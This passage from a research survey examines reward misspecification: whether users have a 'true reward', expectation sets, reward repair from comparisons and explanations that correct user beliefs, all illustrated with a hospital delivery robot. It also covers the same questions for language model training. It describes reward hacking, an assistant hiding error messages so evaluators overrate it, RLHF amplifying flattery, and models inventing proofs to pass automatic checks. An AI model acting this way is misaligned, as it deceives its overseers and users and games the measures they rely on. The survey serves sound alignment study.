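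"Partial" means the user may leave some pairs unranked. The proof that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward (one that depends only on the current step) covers all three kinds of task.

One of their counterexamples translates easily to the hospital. Suppose the robot carries supplies to a ward and returns to the store, and can use the north or the south corridor each way. To spread the wear on the floors, the hospital wants it to come back by the corridor it didn't use on the way out. The state records where the robot is and which way it is heading, but not which corridor it used earlier. The value of a round trip is then the value of the way out plus the value of the way back. Writing N and S for the corridors, we get

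$$V(N,S) + V(S,N) = V(N,N) + V(S,S)$$

because both sides add up the same four parts. If the two acceptable trips were both better than the two unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger, so no reward can make them so.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the complete set of optimal policies exactly when each state has a list of permitted actions and the set consists of every policy that keeps to those lists. In the example, both corridors would have to be on both lists, which would also permit trips that use the same corridor twice.

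Tasks that no reward can express are common, at least in tiny domains. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets fitted no reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies in a set differed greatly from one another.

A designer often needs less than this. The hospital could reward the north corridor on the way out and the south corridor on the way back. Only one of the two acceptable policies would then be optimal, but the robot would still behave acceptably. In a known domain, this approach works whenever some deterministic policy is acceptable, because the designer can subtract 1 for every departure from it. Abel and colleagues' result therefore counts against the idea that a reward can always express everything the user wants, but it is much less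 of an obstacle to someone who only wants the robot to behave acceptably.

### Adding information to the state

Defenders of a true reward can also add information to the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the limits that Abel and colleagues found as limits on rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space. If the ward state also recorded which corridor the robot arrived by, a reward of 1 for returning by the other corridor would capture the task exactly.

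The same reply applies to Theorem 1. Abel and colleagues had already proved a related result, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that suits them all. They conclude that a designer has to know which environment the agent will be in. But if the state includes a label for the building, a single reward can assign different values in the building the nurse imagines and the building where the robot works. This is always possible if each building has a suitable reward of its own.

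The combined reward succeeds, but it is only a list of right answers, one for each building. It predicts nothing about a third building, and the nurse couldn't have written it, since she was wrong about the second. With enough labels, almost anyone has a "true reward" in this sense. The claim that a person has a true reward is informative only if someone fixes the features in advance and the same numbers then predict what the user wants in new places.

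Wishes about probabilities are harder to express with a reward. Suppose the robot will make a single delivery to one of three wards, and fairness requires giving each ward an equal chance. As in the example of the two lifts, no reward can make a random choice the only optimal policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* makes the same point about playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. Giving the robot a record of its past choices doesn't help, because this is its first choice. The hospital could give the robot a die and reward it for going to the ward that matches the roll, but that changes the domain as well as the reward.

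### The best reward for a limited learner

Even a designer who knows exactly how to measure success may do better to write a different reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), build on work in which Singh, Lewis and Barto asked in 2009 where rewards come from. Let $M(\tau)$ be the designer's score for a trajectory $\tau$, and let $\pi_{r,L}$ be the policy that a learner $L$ reaches after training on the reward $r$. The optimal reward for that learner is

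$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{r,L}}\big[M(\tau)\big]$$

Their example is a grid game called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The table compares that score with the best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for their version of the game.

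| Agent's condition | Designer's score per step | Best reward found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

The designer doesn't care about thirst for its own sake. But the reward penalises a hungry agent more if it is also thirsty, which encourages it to drink before it looks for food.

As with the NetHack score, some of the numbers are there only to help the learner. But the example is a poor reason to deny that a true objective exists, because the definition of $r^*$ already contains one, $M$.

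### Experts with a known target

Booth and colleagues used the same game to study how people write rewards. In simulation, they first trained one algorithm on 5,196 reward functions under different settings and ranked the rewards in each setting by the score the agents achieved. The rankings were barely correlated between settings, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.12. For example, one reward led to an average total score between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, but between about 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8. Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is optimal, so not all of this difference comes from learning. But rankings of 107 rewards also disagreed between four algorithms, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

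They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to write a reward for the game and choose an algorithm and its settings. Each participant had an hour and knew the score the agent had to maximise. The ten best would receive a bonus.

| Result | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Reward had the right optimal behaviour with food and water in adjacent corners | 25 of 30 (83%) |
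| Reward also had the right optimal behaviour with food and water in opposite corners | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Overfitted the reward, among those who tried several and passed the easier test | 15 of 22 (68%) |

Of these experts, 53 percent wrote a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts of a very simple game. The main cause was that they graded each condition by how good it seemed and didn't consider how rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. An agent can collect the 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking, and that was the optimal policy under this reward. In addition, 97 percent of participants added hints for the learner, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain score.

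The overfitting figure is less reliable than the others. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as overfitted if the participant had earlier tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Overfitting would normally mean that the final choice did better with the participant's own algorithm, but they didn't check this. Some of the 15 may simply have made a poor final choice.

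These results are a problem for the claim that the reward a user writes is, for that user, the true one. Many participants wrote rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour in a game whose rules they had in front of them. But the researchers supplied the target that these rewards missed, so the study gives no evidence about whether people have stable targets of their own. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that in many situations a measure of the target is difficult to specify, and that their method wouldn't readily apply there.

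Researchers in other studies have faced the same choice. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants chose rewards to match a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, but the researchers had generated the ranking from a task score. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred. This left the researchers with no true reward for calculating regret, so they counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the track, which are much closer to an expectation set. A true reward is supposed to make error measurable, but the researchers had one only when they had made it up.

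### When preferences change

A person may have a definite objective today and a different one tomorrow, and the agent may cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to include such changes. Their model has a family of reward functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, and the agent's actions can change both $\theta$ and the outside world. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function the person might come to have.

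In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100 each time, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. He now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he would want it always to show them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

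Defining what the system should do requires choosing whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities, four of which appear below.

| Whose evaluation counts | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| The person's at each moment, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | From the third step on, it pays to convert Bob |
| The person's at the start, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | The system pushes Derek into a life he will hate, and no one can legitimately change their mind |
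| The person's at the end, $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | The system can ignore Bob's original objections completely |
| Every possible self's, and each must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Doing nothing is often the only policy that qualifies |

One reply is to include Bob's state of mind in the state and write a single reward $R(s,\theta,a)$. Carroll and colleagues answer that this either selects the first row of the table, with its incentive to convert Bob, or leaves the choice open. They grant that a reward based on the whole history can represent whichever choice someone makes, but each choice has its own "true reward" and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to use. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with something beneficial that Bob initially disliked, the numbers could stay the same, but many people would want the system to influence him.

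Defenders of a true objective can reply that many apparent changes of preference are really changes of belief. If the nurse stops objecting to the shortcut because she learns that surgeons no longer use the sterile room, she still wants to prevent infections. Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to call such a case a change of reward. This reply explains many everyday examples, and it probably makes radical change look less common than their model suggests. But it doesn't explain the case of Derek, who could know all the facts about a poet's life and still want it now and hate it later.

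Another reply is that the true objective is what a person would want under ideal conditions, if they knew more and thought faster. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state of mind, and that no known method can reliably correct people's actual answers to match it. This is a strong objection to using ideal preferences as a practical standard, but it doesn't show that such preferences don't exist. Carroll and colleagues say they will argue as if a true reward existed, treating it as a useful abstraction.

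### Whether preferences are the right standard

Even if the nurse's preferences never changed, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) would object to treating them as the target. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a preference isn't the most basic fact about what someone cares about. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that a person has no rate at which to exchange one for another, but a reward function requires such a rate. For the nurse's penalty to be correct, some exact number of minutes saved must be worth one entry into the sterile room, and she may never have had such a number in mind.

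The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. One axiom, completeness, requires that they can compare any two options. If the nurse can compare all outcomes and her choices obey the other axioms, she has a utility function, even if she could not write it down. If some outcomes are truly incomparable for her, several different rewards fit her judgements equally well, and the question of which is the true one has no answer.

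Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. For a hospital robot, infection-control rules might be such a standard. They would still bar the robot from the sterile room if a tired nurse stopped caring whether it went in, even if the robot had persuaded her not to care. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and criticises common training methods for optimising against a fixed snapshot of preferences while people and the world keep changing.

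Someone who still wants a true reward can reply in two ways. First, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to make trade-offs, and controlling traffic or delivering supplies may often qualify. Second, role standards don't remove the need for a target, since a reward can violate the hospital's rules just as it can violate the nurse's preferences. The proposal changes whose objective counts and how people settle it, but it also drops the idea that the objective must assign a single number to every outcome.

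### Whether expectations are a true objective under another name

An expectation set avoids some of these difficulties. It needs no exchange rate between time and infection risk, and it can leave most behaviour unranked. It can also express some wishes that Markov rewards cannot, as the two-corridor task shows, although Mechergui and Sreedharan write that the expressive power of occupancy frequencies parallels that of Markov rewards. Suppose the robot enters a corridor on its first move and again on its third, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its total occupancy of the north corridor, in both directions, is as follows.

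| Way out | Way back | Occupancy of north corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | South | 0.090 |
| South | North | 0.073 |
| North | North | 0.163 |
| South | South | 0 |

Two expectations, that this total should be above 0 and at most 0.1, accept both good policies and reject both bad ones. No Markov reward on the same states can do that. It is also easy to require equal chances for three wards by setting the same occupancy for each. The limits of 0 and 0.1 aren't perfect. A robot that tossed a coin at each end would pass with an occupancy of 0.081, although half its trips would use the same corridor twice.

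Each expectation, however, is a reward function with a threshold. The occupancy of a set of states is the normalised value of a reward that gives 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, so requiring the robot's occupancy of the ward to be above zero means requiring a score above zero on that reward. An expectation set is a list of such requirements that are not combined into a single total. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) reports the related result that several Markov rewards used together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies.

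Like a true reward, the expectation set also stays fixed when the domain changes and is the standard for judging the written reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan have therefore rejected a true *reward* but kept a true objective. Their objective is less demanding because it divides behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable without grading how good or bad it is. This makes it more plausible that ordinary people have such an objective, but it can't represent a person's preference between two failures.

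The change of form also doesn't solve the problem of people changing their minds. The definitions don't include the time at which a person holds the expectations in the set. Bob initially requires that the system never show him conspiracy theories, and later he might require that it sometimes does. No policy satisfies both requirements, so someone again has to decide which one counts. An agent that learned how to ask its questions might also discover which wording makes people most likely to drop a requirement. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm doesn't learn in this way, but the definition of an expectation-aligned policy wouldn't rule it out.

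Expectations can be mistaken too. Suppose the nurse forbids the robot from entering the staff lounge because she thinks night staff sleep there, but they moved out a year ago. A robot that avoids the lounge meets her expectation but doesn't benefit her. We can say her expectation is wrong only by comparing it with her reason for it, which was to let people sleep. Mechergui and Sreedharan argued against rewards on the grounds that a false belief distorted what the user asked for, and a defender of a deeper objective can make the same argument against expectations.

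### Evidence that could decide between them

Whether people have something like a true reward is partly an empirical question, and the experiments described so far don't test it because the experimenters supplied the target or the criteria. A better study would let people choose their own criteria. Researchers could use several methods to ask participants what they require of a robot and what trade-offs they would accept. They could then correct any false beliefs participants have about the robot, move it to a new building and ask again some weeks later.

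A true reward would be a good hypothesis if one set of numbers, fitted to people's early answers, also predicted their later answers in the new building. If people's requirements stayed the same but their trade-offs depended on how the researchers asked, an expectation set would describe them better. If the requirements also shifted after people had learned the facts, neither account would have a fixed target to describe.

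To test whether a robot's behaviour influences people's preferences, the researchers could randomly assign people to watch different behaviour while giving everyone the same information. If those who watched a robot cross the sterile room every day came to object less than the others, their later approval would be weak evidence that the robot had been right to cross it, because its behaviour had helped produce that approval.

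Even a complete record of such changes wouldn't settle which preferences the robot should serve. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function a person could come to have, and those functions still conflict. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, still listed which preferences an AI system should optimise when a person's preferences change as an open question.

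## What counts as resolving a misspecified reward

Researchers who disagree about what a reward is meant to represent also disagree about what would fix a misspecified one. Some want a better reward, some a better policy and some a better-informed user. The main criteria are as follows, where $J_T$ denotes value under the true reward.

- The reward is repaired. Every policy that is optimal for it has the highest possible $J_T$, or falls short by less than a chosen tolerance. A stricter version requires the reward and the true reward to be an unhackable pair.
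- The policy is at least as good as a reference policy, so that $J_T(\pi) \ge J_T(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- The policy is cautious. It has the best worst case, $\min_r\,[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_0)]$, where $r$ runs over the rewards the agent considers possible and $\pi_0$ is a fallback policy.
- The policy meets every one of the user's expectations in the actual domain, or the agent correctly reports that no policy can.
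- The user's beliefs are corrected. The agent's plan is optimal in its own model and, after an explanation, in the user's model too.

Suppose the nurse's true reward subtracts 1 for entering the sterile room, she expects the robot never to enter it, and the porter crosses it on one trip in a hundred.

| What happens | Reward repaired | At least as good as the porter | Best worst case | Expectations met | Plan optimal in both models |
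| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nurse adds a penalty of 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer locks the sterile room | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot keeps to the corridor, with the reward unchanged | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The robot copies the porter | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The robot tells the nurse about the door, then takes the short cut | No | No | No | No | Yes |
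| The corridor is closed, and the robot waits and reports this | No | Depends on the porter's new routine | Yes | Yes | No |

With the door locked, the reward passes every test, because each test applies to the building as it is now. It would fail again if someone unlocked the door, so a designer who wants to reuse the reward in another building has to test it there.

If the nurse's reward is higher for the short cut but the robot keeps to the corridor anyway, the robot does exactly what she wants. Her reward is still faulty, though, and could mislead the next robot. If the corridor is closed, a cautious robot could wait, but the expectations criterion also requires it to make a report.

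### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Designers usually repair a reward by hand. They train an agent, watch what it does and edit the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) automate this process. They write the true reward as the designer's proxy plus an unknown correction $g$, which can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Their method learns $g$ in rounds.

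1. It trains a policy on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. It samples runs from this policy and from a reference policy, pairs them, and asks a person which run in each pair is better.
3. It fits a new correction to all the answers so far.

Many corrections fit the same answers. If the nurse prefers the corridor to the short cut, the correction can lower the value of the short cut or raise the value of the corridor. The method prefers to lower, because in most known cases of reward hacking the proxy gives too much reward to bad behaviour. It minimises

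$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(g) + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{ranked rightly}}{\text{avg}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{avg}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how badly the corrected reward predicts the answers, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes corrections to pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. The $\lambda_2$ term penalizes corrections to the better run in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, which pushes the correction onto the worse run. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ eventually dominates.

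The preference for lowering rewards rather than raising them helps the agent explore. Suppose the hospital robot can also cross the staff lounge in three moves, and nobody minds. Under the plain reward, the short cut is worth 0.81, the lounge 0.729 and the corridor 0.656. The nurse rates the porter's corridor run above the robot's short cut. If the correction lowers the short cut below 0.656, the robot next tries the lounge, which is the best route. If the correction instead raises the corridor above 0.81, the robot stays in the corridor and never tries the lounge. The method can still stop too early, as in an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues where the best option has a low proxy reward, so the agent settles on another that beats the reference policy and never discovers the best.

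Their main guarantee assumes that the person's answers contain no errors and depend only on regret, that the comparisons cover every run the trained or reference policy can produce, and that the corrected reward agrees with every answer. If the trained policy is then the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. Its runs have no regret under the corrected reward, so no reference run has less. The corrected reward ranks each pair of trained and reference runs as the true reward does, so no reference run has less regret under the true reward either.

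This argument proves a slightly stronger result than the theorem, that every run of the trained policy must be at least as good as the *best* run of the reference policy. In the hospital, the porter usually takes the corridor, so a robot that met the assumptions would never cross the sterile room, even though the porter sometimes does. But the theorem guarantees only that the repaired reward is unhackable with respect to the trained and reference policies. The guarantee would not cover a different agent trained on that reward.

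A separate result bounds total regret at roughly $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds, but it applies to a version with extra exploration that the experiments did not use. The main guarantee does not cover the experiments either, because their simulated answers were noisy and depended on total reward instead of regret.

The tests covered the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy reward in the grid also rewards the robot for standing at a sprinkler, which makes the tomatoes look watered when they aren't. Over nine runs per method, reward repair significantly outperformed every rival in at least one round on every task except traffic. No rival significantly outperformed it after the comparisons began, and its policies beat the reference policy on all four tasks. One rival learned a reward from scratch, and after 1,800 comparisons that reward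 favored entering any tomato square, so the agent stayed on a single tomato.

Even so, the method needs a lot of feedback. Each round took 361 comparisons in the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 in the glucose task and 6,241 in the pandemic task, and a program supplied all the answers. The expectation alignment algorithm averaged at most 14.25 questions, but on much simpler problems and with the user's believed domain given in advance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tuned settings such as the learning rate on data that a real designer would not have, because it included runs of a policy trained on the true reward.

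The method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy, which suggests that contrast in the comparisons matters more than a good example. But it failed to reach near-optimal behaviour when the initial reward was also random, so the designer's proxy has to contain some information. Doubling the noise in the answers reduced performance. In the glucose task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true reward, so a repair may hold only for about as much optimisation as the designer used while making it.

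### Correcting the user's beliefs

An agent can also leave the reward alone and change what the user believes. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) gives the example of a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arms and lower its torso before it can move. To someone who doesn't know this and expects it to drive straight off, the extra step looks like a mistake. Once the robot explains that it can move only with its arms tucked, tucking and then moving is the best plan in the person's model too, which is how Sreedharan and colleagues define a successful explanation.

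*Order Matters* (2020) adds that the changes must be consistent with the robot's own model, so the robot cannot tell a convenient lie. A complete explanation has to make the robot's plan optimal in the person's model, while a partial one only has to bring the plan's cost closer to that of the plan the person thinks best. The robot's own model may still be wrong. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) has the robot assume that its model is correct, but notes that an explanation can reveal an error. For instance, if the hospital robot explains that it can open the sterile room, the nurse may reply that builders sealed the door last night.

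These methods were designed to explain plans for a goal that both sides share, and they do not resolve a misspecified reward by themselves. Once the nurse knows about the door, she can see that the shortcut is optimal under her plain reward. The explanation has succeeded, but she still doesn't want the robot in the sterile room.

A minimal explanation can also leave out the fact she would care about most. Suppose the robot crosses the lounge and wakes the night staff. To show that this route is optimal under a reward for arriving, the robot only has to mention the lounge's second door. The sleeping staff don't affect that reward, so the explanation leaves them out.

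Correcting the user's beliefs is much more useful if the user can then rewrite the reward. Suppose the nurse's believed domain now matches the actual one, and she anticipates every optimal policy. If she writes a human-sufficient reward, every optimal policy meets her expectations in the domain she believes in, and therefore in the actual one. Her reward then can't be misspecified under Mechergui and Sreedharan's definitions.

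This route requires the agent to know or find out what the user believes. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot doesn't know the person's model, so it offers an explanation, learns from her response and tries again. The method assumes that her model approximates the robot's, which guarantees that the dialogue ends.

### Hard cases for expectations

In expectation alignment, an expectation is a requirement, not a prediction, so surprising the user isn't a failure in itself. If the nurse doesn't mind the robot crossing the lounge, it meets her expectations when it does so, even though she never foresaw that route.

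A breach that the nurse would welcome is harder to deal with. Suppose the ward has a hatch through which the robot can pass supplies without going in. The nurse would be delighted, because the robot would bring less dirt into the ward. But she required the robot's occupancy of the ward to be above zero, so the delivery fails her criterion. Her mistake was to specify the only means she knew instead of the result she wanted. A requirement that the supplies reach the ward would have allowed the hatch. A reward of 1 for entering the ward has the same flaw, so this case favours a true reward over expectations only if someone describes the true reward more carefully.

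False beliefs can make a user's expectations too strict or too lax. The nurse's expectation is too strict when she protects night staff in a lounge they have left. But suppose she thinks the lounge is empty when a patient with an infection is resting there. She doesn't require the robot to stay out, so a robot that goes through meets all her expectations and may spread the infection. If the robot asked her whether to avoid the lounge, she would say no unless it first told her about the patient. It therefore makes sense to correct relevant beliefs before judging a policy by the user's expectations, but the agent needs some idea of what the user cares about to choose which facts are relevant.

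When no policy can meet every expectation, the criterion requires only that the agent recognise this. Suppose the nurse wants supplies taken to two wards, but the robot can reach the second only through the sterile room, which it is banned from entering. A robot that serves the first ward and reports the problem with the second is more useful than one that stands still and reports it, but neither policy is expectation-aligned, so the criterion can't rank them. A reward or a prioritised list of expectations could. The robot could also report more precisely that the delivery to the second ward conflicts with the ban, and that the delivery to the first does not.

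An expectation-aligned policy can also be very slow, and regret measures the value lost to the delay, which the criterion does not include. If the robot waits for 20 moves before taking the corridor, its value falls to $0.9^{24} = 0.080$, a regret of 0.576. This is more than three quarters of the regret from crossing the sterile room.

Requiring a minimum ward occupancy is a fragile remedy. A minimum of 0.06, for example, would accept a direct trip through the corridor but reject one that someone delayed by a single move. Choosing the aligned policy with the highest written reward works better in the hospital, but it can bring back the original problem elsewhere. Suppose the designers of the CoastRunners agent had required it to finish the race at least sometimes. If circling in the lagoon earns the most points, an agent that maximised its score under that requirement would circle in all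 but a tiny share of races.

### Meeting expectations and seeming to meet them

A designer who judged the tomato robot by the look of the tomatoes would approve of it when it had watered nothing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when people who give feedback see only part of what an agent did. Let $G(\xi)$ be the true return of a run $\xi$, $O(\xi)$ the part of it that the evaluator sees, and $B(\xi'\mid o)$ the probability she gives to run $\xi'$ after seeing $o$. To her, the run looks as good as

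$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B\big(\xi'\mid O(\xi)\big)\,G(\xi')$$

She compares runs by this apparent return, with some noise. If what happened fully determines what she sees, then RLHF with unlimited comparisons trains the agent to maximise the average apparent return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, instead of the average true return, $J$.

Suppose the nurse sees only the ward and still thinks the corridor is the only route. When the robot arrives after two moves, she concludes that it drove quickly. She values the run at 0.81, but its true value is −0.09, so she overestimates it by 0.9. Her feedback trains the robot to take the shortcut.

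An agent can also learn to control what the evaluator sees. In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose half of all attempts fail. A success is worth 1, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 because the user doesn't know to fix it, and an untouched system 0. When the evaluator sees no message, she assigns probability $q$ to the assistant having hidden a failure and $1 - q$ to it having done nothing.

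An assistant that shows its errors has a true value and an apparent value of 0. One that hides them has a true value of −0.5 but an apparent value of $0.5 - q$. Training therefore favours hiding errors whenever $q$ is below 0.5. A more suspicious evaluator would remove the incentive in this case without seeing anything more.

Lang and colleagues prove that such training leads to one or both of two failures, unless the resulting policy is truly optimal. The core of the argument needs only a comparison between the policy that looks best, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, and the policy that is best, $\pi^*$. The former has at least as high a $J_{\text{obs}}$ and, if it isn't truly optimal, a lower $J$. So

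$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}}) \;>\; J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*)$$

The difference between how good a policy looks to the evaluator and how good it is equals her average overestimation minus her average underestimation. If the policy that looks best is not the best policy, it must therefore cause more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy does. Deceptive inflation occurs when an agent appears to do better than it does, for instance by hiding errors. Overjustification occurs when an agent performs worse in order to make a good impression. For example, a hospital robot that stopped for one move in front of a corridor camera to reassure the nurse would reduce the value of its trip from 0.656 to 0.590.

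An evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly about its effects would judge its behavior accurately, and could give correct feedback without watching it at all. This is unrealistic, but it shows that accurate beliefs about an agent can partly replace observation.

A method that learns from the nurse's approval still has this problem, but the definition of an expectation-aligned policy avoids it in principle, because it depends on the states the robot actually visits and not on those the nurse sees.

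### Learning from an evaluator who is mistaken

If the learner knows what the evaluator believes, it can interpret her feedback as a judgment of the behaviour she thought she saw. Lang and colleagues show that feedback interpreted this way sometimes determines the true return up to a constant. In other cases, several returns fit all her feedback, and choosing the wrong one can lead to arbitrarily high regret.

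Few people assign probabilities to complete runs, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the learner accounts for this illusion, it can treat the evaluators' approval as approval of grasping.

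Let $\lambda(\xi)$ list how strongly each feature is really present in a run, $\epsilon(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present in what she sees, and $R$ how much she values each one. Then

$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi)\cdot R \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{feedback}(o) = \epsilon(o)\cdot R$$

The learner is given $\lambda$, $\epsilon$ and the feedback, and must infer $R$. It can't distinguish $R$ from $R + R'$ if $\epsilon(o)\cdot R' = 0$ for every observation $o$. This matters only if $\lambda(\xi)\cdot R'$ is nonzero for some run $\xi$. The ambiguity vanishes if the true features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed she saw. If nothing is known about $R$ in advance, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

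In a simplified version of one of their examples, a person who evaluates code values working code at 1 and a security vulnerability at −3. She rates a working program 1 because she doesn't notice that it has a vulnerability. A learner that takes this rating literally concludes that the program is good. A learner that knows she missed the vulnerability concludes only that working code is worth 1, and still doesn't know the value of a vulnerability. This second learner then shows her another working program with a vulnerability that she does notice, and she rates it −2. The learner can now work out that a vulnerability is worth −3 and that the first program is worth −2, although she still rates that program 1.

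The learner doesn't need the evaluator's exact belief model. Lang and Forré prove that a different model is good enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the evaluator's can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. A more flexible model is more likely to meet the first condition but may also leave more ambiguity. Lang and Forré propose building such models from large pretrained AI systems, but their work is purely theoretical. The hard part in practice would be finding out what a particular evaluator failed to notice.

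### Checking success without the true objective

Calculating regret or testing for unhackability requires a true reward. Even if people can't write down what they want, they can sometimes judge whether a policy beats a reference policy by comparing runs. Those judgements are limited by what people can observe, so a nurse who watches only the ward can't properly compare the two routes.

An engineer can verify that a policy has the best worst case using only the list of candidate rewards, but this doesn't show that the list includes the true reward. An engineer can check a model reconciliation by comparing the robot's model with the user's, or by asking the user to predict what the robot will do. Neither method tests for what the user wants beyond the stated reward, so a plan she would hate can pass.

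The expectations criterion is the easiest to check usefully, provided the list of expectations is complete. If the domain is accurate, a program can compute how often a policy visits each state, or prove that no policy meets every requirement, without knowing how the user would trade requirements against each other. If the domain is uncertain, the hospital has to rely on records of where the robot went. These are better evidence than the nurse's approval, but they can miss rare violations. A robot that enters the sterile room on one trip in a hundred has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 trips without entering it.

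## How the definitions apply to language models

A program can check the hospital robot against the nurse's expectations because the building has only a few states. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Formally, this is also an MDP, in which the state is all the text so far, including any files the model has opened, and the action is the next token. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-token answers. Nobody can solve Mechergui and Sreedharan's linear programs at that size, or ask a user about every state.

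Expectations can still cover large groups of states, such as every transcript in which a coding agent edits a test file. But language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so every transcript has some chance of occurring, and such a policy can't meet a requirement of "never", which sets the occupancy limit at exactly zero. Someone has to choose a small positive limit instead.

The definitions also assume that the person who writes the reward is the person the agent serves. Developers write the rewards that train a language model, but the people who later use it give it instructions and usually no reward. To apply the definitions, we have to decide whose expectations count and what to treat as the reward.

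### The rewards used in training

Wang and colleagues describe three sources of reward. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model $r$ to people's choices between pairs of answers, usually by assuming that the probability of someone preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

If one answer leads by a point, people should prefer it 73 percent of the time. Training then maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model. For a prompt $x$, the best policy under that objective is

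$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers, and flattering answers score one point more than the others. After training, the share of flattering answers is 45 percent if the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5 and 94 percent if it is 0.2, so a modest bias in the reward can make flattery the model's normal behaviour when the penalty is weak.

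Developers can also have another AI model judge the answers. This is easier to do on a large scale, but the reward then fails to penalize flaws the judge misses. For mathematics and programming, developers often use automatic checks, such as whether the final answer is right or the code passes its tests. These checks do not assess how the model reached its answer. A model that properly proves 90 percent of its answers scores below one that gets 95 percent right by guessing and inventing proofs. If the developers want sound proofs, the check and their true reward are a hackable pair. An invented proof of a right answer also receives the maximum reward, so the check is misspecified under Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition too, provided the developers did not foresee such proofs.

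### Three errors with similar results

A developer may train a model on a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this goal misspecification. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate.

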